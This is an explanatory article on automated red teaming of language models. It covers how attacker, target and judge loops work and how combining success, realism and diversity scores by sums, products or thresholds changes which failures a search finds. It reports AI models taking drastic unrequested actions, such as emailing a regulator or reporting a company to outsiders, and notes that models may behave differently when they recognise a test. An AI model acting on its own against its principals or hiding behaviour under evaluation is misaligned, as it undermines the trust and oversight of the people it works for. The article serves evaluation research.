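# How the way objectives are combined shapes which failures adversarial search finds

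## What is adversarial search, and why is attack success not enough?

Adversarial search tests a system by looking for inputs that make it fail. The search uses the result of each attempt to help choose the next one, whereas a fixed test set stays the same whatever the results. Researchers use the method on language models, where it is usually called automated red teaming, and on the driving software of simulated vehicles.

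Adversarial search needs a score to show which attempts are worth building on. The obvious score is attack success, meaning how clearly the system failed. Testers also want failures that could happen in real use, triggered by language a person might type, and they want many different ones. They then have several scores and must decide how to combine them, which affects the failures the search finds.

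### Attacker, target and judge

The system under test is the target. An attacker, which can be a language model or a simpler algorithm, proposes inputs to it. A judge, usually a classifier or another language model, evaluates the result and returns a success score, here a number from 0 to 1. The attacker uses the score to propose a better input, and the loop repeats.

Anthropic built this loop into Petri, an open-source testing tool that it released in October 2025. In one group of tests, the attacker invents a company, gives the target a routine job such as summarising documents, and plants evidence of wrongdoing among the files. The tests check whether the target will report the company to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic considers such reporting inappropriate for current models, which often misread their situation and could leak private data. In some versions the supposed wrongdoing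 was putting sugar in candy, and models sometimes tried to report it anyway. The results depended heavily on how much freedom to act the target's instructions gave it and whether the company's leaders were complicit. A search can focus on details like these once it has scores to compare.

There are three main ways to run the loop. One is reinforcement learning, which changes the attacker itself. The attacker writes a batch of attacks, the judge scores them, and a training step makes the high-scoring ones more likely next time.

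Evolutionary search modifies a pool of attacks without changing the models. In the version that *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes, the algorithm picks parent attacks from an archive, mutates or recombines them, and updates the archive with the offspring.

A prompted auditor is a capable general-purpose model with written instructions and no special training. It plans a scenario, talks to the target over many turns, invents the results of the target's tool calls, and can return to an earlier point in the conversation to try a different approach. Petri works this way, and Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

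### What happens when success is the only score

In the classic demonstration, *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model, the attacker, write questions for a 280-billion-parameter chatbot while a classifier flagged offensive replies. Before any training, the attacker wrote half a million questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The team then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rose steeply near the top. A question whose reply the classifier rated 99% likely to be offensive earned twice as much as one whose reply was rated 90%. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", in variations on asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

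Researchers use the term "mode collapse" for this drift, in which the attacker settles on a few high-scoring attacks and repeats them. It happened here even though Perez and colleagues had tried to prevent it by penalizing the attacker for straying from its starting point. The 78% comes from the run with the weakest penalty. With the strongest penalty they tried, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human adversaries. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) reports that removing the diversity term from the reward made the attacker collapse onto a very narrow range of prompts.

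*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers with GRPO, a newer form of reinforcement learning that compares each attack with others written for the same goal. The diversity of the attacks still tended to collapse, and two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem.

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, then repeated the experiment with a reward for success alone, training attacker and target in alternation. By the end, all three attackers reached every one of 26 test goals within eight attempts, up from 15–23% of goals before training. The attacks had also become more alike, which was not visible in the success rate. The average distance between attacks on the same goal, measured on numerical representations of their text, had fallen by 37–39%. Some of that fall may reflect longer attacks,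 since it was 28–32% when Tava compared attacks of similar length. Requests framed as fiction or as a hypothetical grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late, though they ended at 79% in one run and 32% in another.

This is unsurprising given how the reward is calculated. The attacker writes 16 attacks per goal, and each scores 1 or 0. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, each success gets a training weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. These weights are the same whether the four successful attacks use four different ideas or repeat one.

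Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that from the first update, successful attacks were more similar to one another than the attempts as a whole. Training the attacker on these successes makes its next batch more likely to resemble them, and attacks that resembled earlier successes were more likely to succeed. Late in one run, 83–88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Retraining the target doesn't seem to cause this loss of variety, because against a target that never changed, the attacker lost variety sooner and ended up with about as little. That comparison rests on one run per condition, so it is only suggestive.

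Evolutionary search can also keep selecting one effective family of attacks when it uses a single harmfulness score, as *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

Selecting for attack success also makes prompted auditors' audits less realistic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) gave a Petri auditor a large budget to try many branches of each scenario, then picked the branch with the most concerning behaviour. These branches showed more concerning behaviour than audits that had spent similar compute on realism, but were far less realistic. They were also three to five times as long as ordinary audits, which could explain part of the gap.

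### Realism, fluency and diversity

Realism is how much an input or test scenario resembles what the target would meet in real use. Testers want it because a failure that needs a bizarre input may never occur outside the test. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* that methods that optimise individual prompts tend to find highly tuned ones that are unlikely to turn up even in a very large deployment. Realism also matters because a capable model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

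Scoring realism is harder than defining it. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, compared three methods:

- Count how often the target remarks that it seems to be in a test. This misses any suspicion that the target doesn't voice.
- Ask a model to rate the transcript from 0 to 10. The rater sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.
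- Show a model a test transcript next to a real one and ask which is which. The share of pairs in which the test passes for the real thing is the realism win rate.

Kissane and colleagues prefer the win rate, but its value depends on which real transcripts are used in the comparison. When they paired real transcripts with each other, one judge model consistently rated real conversations about harmful requests as less realistic than mundane ones. A search that maximises such a score would steer away from harmful conversations, including those that people really have.

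Current audtranscripts are still far from realistic. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism win rates of 2% for ordinary Petri audits of Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, where indistinguishable transcripts would score about 50%. Revising each of the auditor's actions for realism raised these rates to 7% and 6%. It also changed which failures appeared. GPT-5.5 had often taken drastic steps that nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, but the realistic audits no longer created the situation that triggered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, went along more often with harm hidden in routine work, which it had refused when the cruder audits made the harm obvious. A secondary criterion such as realism can therefore change the kinds of failures found as well as their number.

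Fluency is how closely an attack resembles ordinary, well-formed language. A common way to score it is with a classifier that detects gibberish, which *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses. Another is the probability that a pretrained language model assigns to the text. Perez and colleagues wanted fluent questions because some search methods produce nonsensical strings of characters, which represent few of the failures users might run into. Fluency differs from realism, because a grammatical question can be one that nobody would ask, and real users make typing errors.

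Diversity is how much the attacks found differ from one another. Perez and colleagues scored it by the overlap in word sequences between questions, and Tava scored it by distances between text representations. Testers want diversity for coverage, because repeated examples of one failure only help a developer fix that failure. Diversity can also help the attacker. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a reward for attacks unlike a reference set slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of goal and raised it on unfamiliar ones, although with some settings the same reward made training collapse.

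A judge can score an attack's realism and fluency without seeing any other attacks, but diversity is a property of the whole set. For example, the question about being invisible is fluent, and a person might well ask it, so a judge looking at it alone would find no fault with it. The problem is that most of the other questions in the set are the same. How much a new attack adds to diversity depends on what the search has already found, so a question that would be valuable as the first of its kind can be worthless if the search has already found many like it.

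### Over-sampled compared with what?

A failure type is a group of failures that share a cause, a topic or a way of being triggered. The sampling ratio measures how much a search favours a given type. It is the type's share of the failures found, divided by its share of a reference population of failures. The search over-samples the type if the ratio is above 1 and under-samples it if the ratio is below 1.

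Suppose a tester searches for failures in a cooking assistant and finds 200: 160 rude jokes, 30 pieces of wrong allergy advice and 10 leaked phone numbers. The table compares these invented figures with three reference populations and gives the sampling ratio in brackets. In the last column, a rude joke counts as 1 unit of harm, a piece of wrong allergy advice as 10 and a leaked phone number as 6.

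| Failure type | Found by the search | Failures in deployment | All possible failures | Deployment failures weighted by harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude joke | 80% | 40% (2.0) | 90% (0.89) | 6.7% (12) |
| Wrong allergy advice | 15% | 50% (0.30) | 2% (7.5) | 83.3% (0.18) |
| Leaked phone number | 5% | 10% (0.50) | 8% (0.63) | 10% (0.50) |

The same search under-samples wrong allergy advice by a factor of more than three relative to deployment, but over-samples it by a factor of more than seven relative to all possible failures. Whether a failure type is over-sampled therefore depends on the reference population, and the right reference population depends on the purpose. Deployment suits a company that wants to predict complaints. A developer defending against deliberate attackers cares about every input that works, however rare, while a decision about release probably calls for weighting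 failures by harm.

Failures in the deployment column depend on both how often a kind of query goes wrong and how common it is, as Rahn and colleagues note. A category with 1% of traffic that fails 20% of the time yields as many failures as one with 20% of traffic that fails 1% of the time. An attacker rewarded only for success will target the category that fails 20% of the time and has no reason to search the other, even though users would encounter failures from both equally often.

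Test suites also contain a reference population, even if no one chose it carefully. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) cautions that its absolute scores depend on how many of the starting scenarios could plausibly bring out a given behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary".

Tava's figures let us calculate late sampling ratios, using successes from early in training as the reference. The ratio is about 4.4 (63.2 divided by 14.4) for fictional and hypothetical framing, and about 0.3 for requests to put the content in another format, such as a translation or a list. The target was also changing, so these ratios do not isolate the attacker's own drift.

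### Five ways to combine the scores

Suppose one attack scores 0.9 for success and 0.2 for realism, and another scores 0.6 and 0.7. Which should the search build on? A combination rule answers that, and five are in common use:

- A weighted sum multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results, so that strength on one score can make up for weakness on another.
- A product multiplies the scores together, so that one score near zero sinks the whole.
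- A threshold rule requires one score to pass a set level and then maximises another.
- Strict priority ranks candidates on one score and looks at the second only to separate candidates that are equal on the first.
- Pareto comparison keeps every candidate that no other candidate matches or beats on all scores while beating it on at least one.

Working systems often combine objectives in more than one way. In the training method of Bullwinkel and colleagues, the judge multiplies several criteria to produce each score, so an attack must meet more than one of them to score well. The training step then rescales the separate scores and combines them in a weighted sum.

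## How do the five rules rank the same failures?

Suppose a search finds six failures in one assistant. The table describes each failure, with invented scores for success and realism.

| Failure | Description | Success | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Near-gibberish that causes a severe breach | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| B | A contrived role-play | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| C | An unusual but plausible request | 0.52 | 0.52 |
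| D | An ordinary request that draws a moderate fault | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| E | An everyday request that draws a slight fault | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| F | A weaker version of C | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Success falls as realism rises from A to E. F scores lower than C on both, so there is no obvious reason to prefer F to C.

### The rankings

In the formulas below, s stands for the success score and r for the realism score.

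| Rule | Formula | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 0.5 × s + 0.5 × r | A and E (0.54), C (0.52), D (0.51), B (0.50), F (0.475) |
| Product, equal exponents | s × r | C (0.270), F (0.225), D (0.216), B (0.210), A and E (0.098) |
| Threshold on success | Highest r among candidates with s ≥ 0.5 | C, F, B, A; D and E fail the threshold |
| Threshold on realism | Highest s among candidates with r ≥ 0.3 | B, C, F, D, E; A fails the threshold |
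| Strict priority for success | Highest s; r only breaks ties | A, B, C, F, D, E |
| Strict priority for realism | Highest r; s only breaks ties | E, D, C, F, B, A |
| Pareto comparison | Drop a candidate if another at least matches it on both scores and beats it on one | A, B, C, D and E stay, in no order; F goes |

The weighted sum is w × s + (1 − w) × r, where w lies between 0 and 1. A and E tie for first place at equal weights, and any other weight puts one of them alone in first. C scores 0.52 at every weight because its two scores are equal. A scores at least 0.54 when w is 0.5 or more, and E does when w is 0.5 or less, so one of them is always ahead of C. B overtakes A only when w falls below about 0.42, where E is far ahead of both. D overtakes E only when w rises above about 0.57, where A is far ahead of both.

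Even a mild preference, which a tester might choose as a compromise, makes the weighted sum rank these failures in the same order as strict priority. With a weight of 0.6 on success and 0.4 on realism, the order is A, B, C, F, D, E, the same as when success has strict priority and realism only breaks ties. Swapping the weights gives the same order as strict priority for realism.

The product reverses much of this. C comes first, and the sum's joint winners come last. But F comes second, ahead of B and D, because its two scores are close together, which the product favours. This does no harm if the search keeps only the best candidate. A search that kept the best three would keep C, F and D and lose B, even though F is just a weaker version of C. The sum has the same kind of problem at 60/40, where it ranks F above D and E.

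The threshold rule's winner depends on which score has the threshold and on the threshold's exact level. B's realism is exactly 0.30, so raising the realism threshold to 0.31 would eliminate B and make C the winner. Miettinen and Hakanen (2017), in *Why Use Interactive Multi-Objective Optimization in Chemical Process Design?*, point out that a threshold rule will never find a promising solution just on the wrong side of the threshold. They also show that ties must be handled carefully. A seventh failure with a success score of 0.60 and a realism score of 0.52 would tie with C under the threshold on success, although it is clearly better. Using the other score to break ties fixes this.

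Under strict priority, the second score makes no difference here because no two failures have the same success score or the same realism score. This will usually be true when scores are finely graded.

Pareto comparison drops F because C beats it on both scores. C is the only failure on the list that does, so F would have stayed on the Pareto front if the search had not found C. A failure on the front may therefore be dropped as the search continues. Miettinen and Hakanen make the same point about evolutionary methods, whose results may be unbeaten only within the current population.

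Pareto comparison also becomes less decisive as testers add scores. *Methods for Multi-Objective Optimization* (Giagkiozis and Fleming, 2015) explains that with k scores, any candidate divides the space of possible scores into 2^k regions. One region contains candidates that are better on every score, and another contains candidates that are worse on every score. Candidates in the remaining regions are better on some scores and worse on others, so Pareto comparison cannot rank them against the original candidate. These regions make up two of the four when there are two scores, and 30 of the 32 when there are five. If the scores were independent, the chance that one of two random candidates is better than the other on every score would fall from 1 in 2 with two scores to 1 in 16 with five.

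### Why a weighted sum skips the middle

On a plot with success on the horizontal axis and realism on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. The winner is the first failure the line touches as it slides inwards from beyond the top right corner.

At equal weights, the line touches A and E together at s + r = 1.08. B, C and D lie behind it because their scores add up to only 1.00, 1.04 and 1.02. Changing the weights tilts the line, so that it touches only A or only E. *Add or multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) gives a similar example, in which a manager is choosing an assistant. One applicant scores 9 on the first quality and 1 on the second, another scores the reverse, and a third is a reasonable all-rounder. No choice of weights selects the all-rounder.

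A weighted sum can find only points on the edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Neussel and Stein (2026), in *On supportedness-promoting image space transformations in multiobjective optimization*, prove the general result that a point can have the best weighted sum in the original set exactly when it can have the best weighted sum in the whole hull. The hull contains every weighted average of the original points, so if some average of other candidates beats a candidate on both scores, no weighted sum will pick that candidate.

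All three of the middle failures fail this test:

- An equal mixture of A and E averages 0.54 on both scores, which beats C.
- Three parts A to one part E averages 0.76 for success and 0.32 for realism, which beats B.
- One part A to three parts E averages 0.32 and 0.76, which beats D.

This is because the weighted sum of the mixture of A and E is the average of their weighted sums. If the mixture has a higher weighted sum than C, at least one of A and E must too.

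The mixture is a poor substitute for C, however. Half of it is gibberish and the other half is a slight fault, whereas C is one plausible request that gets a clearly faulty reply. The weighted sum has no way to express this difference. (A threshold that attacks have to meet only on average would accept the mixture too.)

Tofallis describes a case from Poland, where a law on public tenders required greater openness about the weights used to combine criteria. The organisers found that they had to accept either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one.

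Whether a weighted sum misses anything depends on the shape of the Pareto front. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, explain geometrically why the method reaches every part of the front only when the front is convex. They were minimising their objectives. When a search maximises scores, the equivalent condition is that the front bulges outwards, towards the top right corner. The front from A to E sags slightly inwards. If C had scored 0.55 on both objectives, it would have won at equal weights. Testers rarely know the shape in advance, and Miettinen and Hakanen note that convexity is hard to check when the objectives come from a black box. A language model scored by a judge is a black box in this sense.

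Das and Dennis also examined a second problem that occurs even when the front has a favourable shape. Evenly spaced weights do not usually give evenly spaced solutions, because each weight selects the point where the front has a particular slope. Suppose the attainable failures form the curve r = 1 − s², which bulges outwards, and a tester tries eleven weights on success, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Most of the weights give failures towards the two ends of the curve. The first five, from 0 to 0.4, give failures with success scores of 0.33 or less. The next two give scores of 0.50 and 0.75, and the last four give the same extreme failure, with a success score of 1 and no realism.

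This unevenness can be large. *Multiobjective Optimization (II)*, an MIT lecture by Alfaris, compares methods on a standard problem with a convex front. Each method produced 17 solutions. The variance of the gaps between neighbouring solutions was more than 100 times as large for the weighted sum as for a method that adapts its weights to fill the gaps.

Trying more weights won't find a candidate off the hull. The lecture notes *Decision Methods and Models* define a candidate's support as the set of weights at which it wins. When the list of candidates is finite, a candidate with any support often wins over a whole range of weights. In the running example, E wins at every weight on success below 0.5 and A wins at every weight above 0.5, while B, C and D have no support. A tester who tried a thousand weights would see A and E about 500 times each, and might wrongly conclude that the assistant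 has only two kinds of failure worth knowing about.

### How a product reaches the middle

The general product is s^a × r^b, where the exponents a and b act as weights. Its logarithm is a × log s + b × log r, a weighted sum of the log scores. Taking the logarithm does not change which candidate scores highest, so maximizing the product is equivalent to maximizing that sum.

Taking logarithms spreads low scores apart and squeezes high ones together. In natural logarithms, a drop from 0.52 to 0.10 is a change of 1.65, while a rise from 0.52 to 0.98 is a change of only 0.63. A and E each have one very low score, so they move a long way back relative to C. The front sags between A and E in the original plot but bulges outward in the logarithmic one, so a straight line can touch it at any of its failures.

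Unequal exponents can therefore select B or D. Squaring success gives s² × r, which selects B (0.147) over C (0.141). Squaring realism gives s × r², which selects D with a score of 0.156. Selecting an extreme failure requires a higher power. Cubing success (s³ × r) still selects B, but raising it to the fourth power (s⁴ × r) selects A.

The next table compares how much of each rule's range of settings leads to each failure. For the sum, the setting is the weight on success. For the product, it is the exponent on success when the two exponents add up to 1. For the threshold rule, it is the level of realism required.

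| Winner | Weighted sum | Product | Threshold on realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 23% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 12% | 20% |
| C | 0% | 28% | 22% |
| D | 0% | 15% | 20% |
| E | 50% | 22% | 26% |
| None qualifies | 0% | 0% | 2% |

The percentages depend on the invented scores, but the geometry determines which entries are zero. F has no row because C beats it under all three rules at every setting where either of them could win. As the threshold moves, each of the other five failures wins in turn. Miettinen and Hakanen confirm that a threshold rule can find any Pareto-optimal solution, whatever the shape of the front.

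Neussel and Stein show that applying an increasing transformation to each score leaves the Pareto front unchanged, and that some of these transformations also preserve every winner a weighted sum could have found. Taking logarithms of positive scores is one of them. Any failure that ranks first under a weighted sum for some choice of weights can therefore also rank first under a product for some choice of exponents.

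But a product cannot rank every failure on the front first. Suppose the search had found only A, E and a new failure that scored 0.30 on both criteria. Neither A nor E beats the new failure on both criteria, so it belongs on the front. Its product with equal exponents is 0.090, compared with 0.098 for each of the other two, and no other exponents rank it first. Taking logarithms changes the shape of the front by a fixed amount, which is enough for a product to rank B, C or D first with suitable exponents, but not this failure.

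Under an equal-weight sum, an extra 0.01 of realism always makes up for a loss of 0.01 of success. Under an equal product, the loss it makes up for depends on the starting scores. That loss is about 0.09 at A, where realism is low, and only about 0.001 at E.

Tofallis recommends adding scores when a fixed exchange rate between them seems right across their whole range, and multiplying them when it seems more natural for a 1% gain on one to always make up for a fixed percentage loss on the other. The choice sometimes matters very little. When he multiplied four criteria for 83 British business schools, their ranks differed by less than one place on average from a published ranking that added them. The rules probably disagree more when improving one score tends to worsen the other, as with success and realism here.

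### Sum, product and minimum as one family

The sum and the product are two members of a larger family called the power means. For two scores with equal weights, the power mean is

((s^p + r^p) / 2)^(1/p)

where the number p controls how much a low score counts against a candidate. At p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which ranks candidates exactly as an equal-weight sum does. As p approaches 0, it becomes the square root of s × r, which ranks them as the product does. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lower of the two scores, so a candidate is only as good as its weakest point.

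| Failure | p = 1 (sum) | p = 0.5 | p = 0 (product) | p → −∞ (minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.540 | 0.427 | 0.313 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.500 | 0.479 | 0.458 | 0.300 |
| C | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| D | 0.510 | 0.487 | 0.465 | 0.300 |
| E | 0.540 | 0.427 | 0.313 | 0.100 |
| F | 0.475 | 0.475 | 0.474 | 0.450 |

The product corresponds to p = 0, even though the power mean formula would divide by zero there. A transformation used in *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) makes the connection clear. It replaces each score t with (t^p − 1)/p before averaging, which gives the same ranking as the power mean. As p approaches 0, the transformed score approaches the natural logarithm of t. At p = 0.01, for example, a score of 0.52 becomes −0.652, and its natural logarithm is −0.654.

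Armstrong and Mattei studied elections, where the numbers being combined are the benefits different voters would get from a candidate. In that field, the sum is called utilitarian welfare, the product Nash welfare, and the minimum egalitarian welfare. *Projection Optimization* (2025) applies the same family to AI training, using a weighted version with p no greater than 1 to combine several rewards for a language model.

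*Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025) cites the property that a power mean never falls as p rises. In the table, p falls from left to right, so no failure's combined score goes up. C's stays the same because its two scores are equal, while A and E lose the most because their two scores are furthest apart. C overtakes them once p drops below about 0.91. Even this small step away from adding changes the winner in this example because C started only 0.02 behind.

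With a lower p, weights can also select more of the failures on the front. For the minimum, weighting means dividing each score by a chosen number before taking the lower result. Dividing success by 0.70 and realism by 0.30 gives B a 1 on both. Every other failure has at least one score below B's, so its weighted minimum is below 1. C comes closest, at 0.74. The same method can select any failure on the front, including the one that the product could not select, which scores 0.30 on both criteria.

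The Chebyshev rule is closely related to the weighted minimum. It measures how far each candidate falls short of an ideal point on each objective, and picks the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Giagkiozis and Fleming note that, with suitable weights, this rule can find every Pareto-optimal point, which some combination rules cannot.

One rule between the plain sum and the Chebyshev rule squares the shortfalls from a perfect score of 1 before adding them. In the running example, squaring is enough to make every point on the front reachable. As the weight on success rises, the winner changes from E to D at about 0.20, to C at 0.37, to B at 0.65 and to A at 0.78. Neussel and Stein (2026), in *Attainability of properly efficient points via weighted norm scalarization*, describe an earlier result that for any finite list of candidates, some power is high enough to do this.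 The power needed depends on the list and can be cumbersome to calculate.

### What a change of scale does

So far we have taken the scores at face value, but they partly reflect arbitrary choices, such as whether a judge's ratings start at 0 or 1. Changing one of these choices can change which failure ranks first, even if the change looks harmless.

*Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) sets out the standard approach, in which a comparison is meaningful if it stays true after every change that its scale allows. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and an arbitrary unit, so every value can be multiplied by the same positive constant. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the zero is arbitrary too, so adding a constant is also allowed. On an ordinal scale only the order matters, so any increasing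 transformation is allowed. If a comparison involves several scales, it has to stay true when each scale changes independently.

The table shows what happens to each rule's ranking when one score changes and the other stays the same.

| Change to one score | Weighted sum | Product | Threshold | Strict priority | Pareto comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive constant | Can change | Same | Same if the threshold changes too | Same | Same |
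| Add a constant | Same | Can change | Same if the threshold changes too | Same | Same |
| Any other increasing transformation | Can change | Can change | Same if the threshold changes too | Same | Same |

Suppose a new judge gives every failure exactly half its old realism score. The failures and their order on realism are unchanged, but under a sum with equal weights, A now ranks first alone and E drops from joint first to last. Under the product, every score halves, so the ranking stays the same.

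Adding a constant has the opposite effect. It raises every weighted sum by the same amount, so their order doesn't change, but it can change the order of the products. If a more lenient judge moved every realism score halfway to 1, A's realism would rise from 0.10 to 0.55 and its product would become 0.539, the highest of the six. C would come third, with 0.395, and the full order would be A, B, C, F, D, E, the same as under strict priority for success. The product ranks an unrealistic attack low only if the judge gives it a realism score near zero.

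At the other extreme, a realism score of zero makes the product zero, however severe the breach, unless the tester sets a minimum above zero for that score. Tofallis calls this a veto when the scores come from a panel of judges.

The lenient judge would also change the threshold rule's ranking if the tester forgot to adjust the threshold. All six failures would pass a realism threshold of 0.3, and A would rank first because it scores highest on success.

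Researchers sometimes reshape a score deliberately, as Perez and colleagues did with their steeply rising reward. In the running example, the function −ln(1 − s), which rises in the same way, turns A's success score of 0.98 into 3.91 and C's 0.52 into 0.73. A then wins the equal-weight sum by a wide margin and the equal product narrowly, with 0.391 to C's 0.382. A tester who relied on the product to favour balanced failures would lose that effect by making the success reward this steep.

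Testers may normalise the scores to make them comparable before adding them, but the choice of normalisation can change the ranking. Tofallis gives an example with two candidates, one scoring 9 and 3 on two criteria and the other scoring 1 and 8, with weights of 2/5 and 3/5. Dividing each score by the highest on that criterion makes the second candidate win by 0.644 to 0.625. Dividing by the total on that criterion instead makes the first win by 0.524 to 0.476. In a larger example with six candidates, one of them ranked anywhere from second place to last depending on which of four common normalisations Tofallis applied.

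Normalisation also makes a candidate's rank depend on which others are present. In another of Tofallis's examples, removing the two weakest of five candidates and normalising again reversed the order of the remaining three. The same thing can happen in attacker training when the training step rescales each score within a group of attacks before adding the scores together. If every attack in a group is about equally realistic, dividing by the small spread turns minor differences in realism into large ones. How much realism counts relative to success can then vary from group to group, even though the stated weights stay the same.

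How much this matters depends on what the scores mean. If the realism score is a win rate against real transcripts, zero has a clear meaning and multiplying is at least defensible. If it is a model's rating from 0 to 10, a 4 may not be twice as realistic as a 2, and the step from 2 to 4 may not equal the step from 6 to 8. The ratings may be reliable only as an ordering, in which case strict priority, Pareto comparison and a suitably adjusted threshold are safer.

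Ignoring the size of the differences makes these rules robust, but it can also be a weakness. Suppose the search found another severe breach, with a success score of 0.97 and a realism score of 0.90. Most testers would want to see it before A. Strict priority for success would still rank A first because A's success score is 0.01 higher, a difference that could easily be noise in the judge's rating. Pareto comparison would keep both failures without preferring either.

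## What does adding the scores find and miss?

A weighted sum lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, which is usually called compensation. At equal weights, for example, the near-gibberish failure A outranks the plausible failure C because A scores 0.46 higher on success and only 0.42 lower on realism.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) give a harmless example in *MO-GRPO*. They trained small language models to translate English into readable Japanese, with a reward that added a readability score to an accuracy score. One model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. In the published example, its simple English answer scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, while a Japanese translation scored 0.40 and 0.69. The English answer therefore earned the higher reward, 1.56 to 1.09.

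### Two kinds of attack that a sum favours

When success has most of the weight, a high success score can make up for low realism, so adding the scores favours severe but implausible failures. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for success and 0.4 for realism. An attack that fully succeeds with no realism scores 0.6, which beats every attack that scores below 0.6 on both criteria. A tester therefore misses moderately severe failures that could plausibly happen.

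When success is hard to get, adding the scores also typically produces varied or fluent attacks that don't succeed. Suppose an attacker can write harmless prompts with a novelty score of 0.9 or genuine attacks with a novelty score of 0.7, and the reward is success plus novelty. If half the genuine attacks succeed, their average reward is 1.2, compared with 0.9 for the harmless prompts. Against a more robust target, where only 5% succeed, their average reward falls to 0.75, and training will push the attacker towards the harmless prompts. The break-even success rate is 20%, and halving the weight on success raises it to 40%.

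Novelty does seem to reduce success in this way. Tava found that attacks resembling earlier successes succeeded 10–15 percentage points more often than attacks closest to earlier failures. If success is scored as 0 or 1 and weighted equally with novelty, a novelty gain of more than about 0.15 would outweigh the second group's lower success rate.

### The reward in curiosity-driven red teaming

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained the best-known attacker that uses a sum of scores, in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*. To prevent mode collapse, they rewarded the attacker for prompts unlike its earlier ones. Their full reward has six terms.

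| Term | What it adds to the reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reply | A classifier's probability that the target's reply is toxic | 1 |
| Divergence from a reference model | A penalty for drifting away from the prompts that the original, untrained attacker would write | 0.001 |
| Entropy | A bonus for prompts to which the attacker itself gave a low probability, which keeps its output random | 0.01 |
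| Gibberish | A penalty equal to a classifier's probability that the prompt is gibberish | 1 |
| Novel wording | A penalty for sharing word sequences with earlier prompts | 1 |
| Novel meaning | A penalty for having a text representation similar to those of earlier prompts | 1 |

The two novelty terms can together outweigh success. If we ignore the two terms with tiny weights and assume each novelty penalty runs from 0 to 1, a fluent prompt that exactly repeats earlier ones and draws a certainly toxic reply would score 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, while a fluent, completely new prompt that draws a harmless reply would score 0. Real prompts differ much less in novelty, so these terms usually have a smaller effect, but the formula doesn't require an attack to work.

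Hong and colleagues used GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters, as the attacker. In one experiment, it added a few words to the opening of a film review, which another GPT-2 then continued. An attacker trained with the full reward drew about as many toxic continuations as one trained without the entropy and novelty terms, and its prompts were much more varied. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the attacker with the full reward drew more toxic replies and also used more varied prompts. Hong and colleagues suggest that better exploration helped it find prompts that worked.

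They also tested the terms separately. The entropy bonus slightly raised success and variety in meaning but did not increase variety in wording. Rewarding novel wording increased both kinds of variety, and all three terms together gave the most variety. Raising the penalty for divergence, which Perez and colleagues had used to preserve variety, made prompts more diverse but produced fewer toxic replies.

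In sample prompts against Dolly-v2-7B, one of the instruction-following models, the attacker without the extra terms asked the same question in seven of nine. The curiosity-driven attacker's nine prompts are all different, but five are about sex. The reward was for new wording and meaning, and an attacker can produce both without changing the topic. *RedTopic* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a later attacker called CALM, which kept writing about assassins. CALM's wording varied almost as much as that of the paper's own attacker, but its topics varied less than a tenth as much.

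Hong and colleagues then attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic replies. They found 196 prompts whose replies the classifier rated as toxic. If this run produced 40,000 prompts, as the earlier instruction-following runs did, that is about 0.5% of them. Some of these successes look like classifier errors. One prompt asked what a child can do for a parent, and the target replied that the question made no sense because children cannot support anyone. The classifier gave this silly, untrue reply an 85% chance of being toxic, and it gave 94% to a reply explaining that a language model cannot become a doctor.

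Sixteen people wrote 100 prompts between them to provoke the same model, and none got a reply rated above 50%. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign of the automated method's strength. The automated search may also have been better at finding the classifier's mistakes, which people had no reason to look for.

### A diversity term that sometimes broke training

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* tested a similar sum on a newer attacker, Qwen3-8B. The aim was to train an attacker that could pursue any goal described in plain language, including goals it had not seen in training. Without a diversity term, the best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on goals seen in training, up from 34% before training. On unseen goals, it succeeded 29% of the time, up from 21%.

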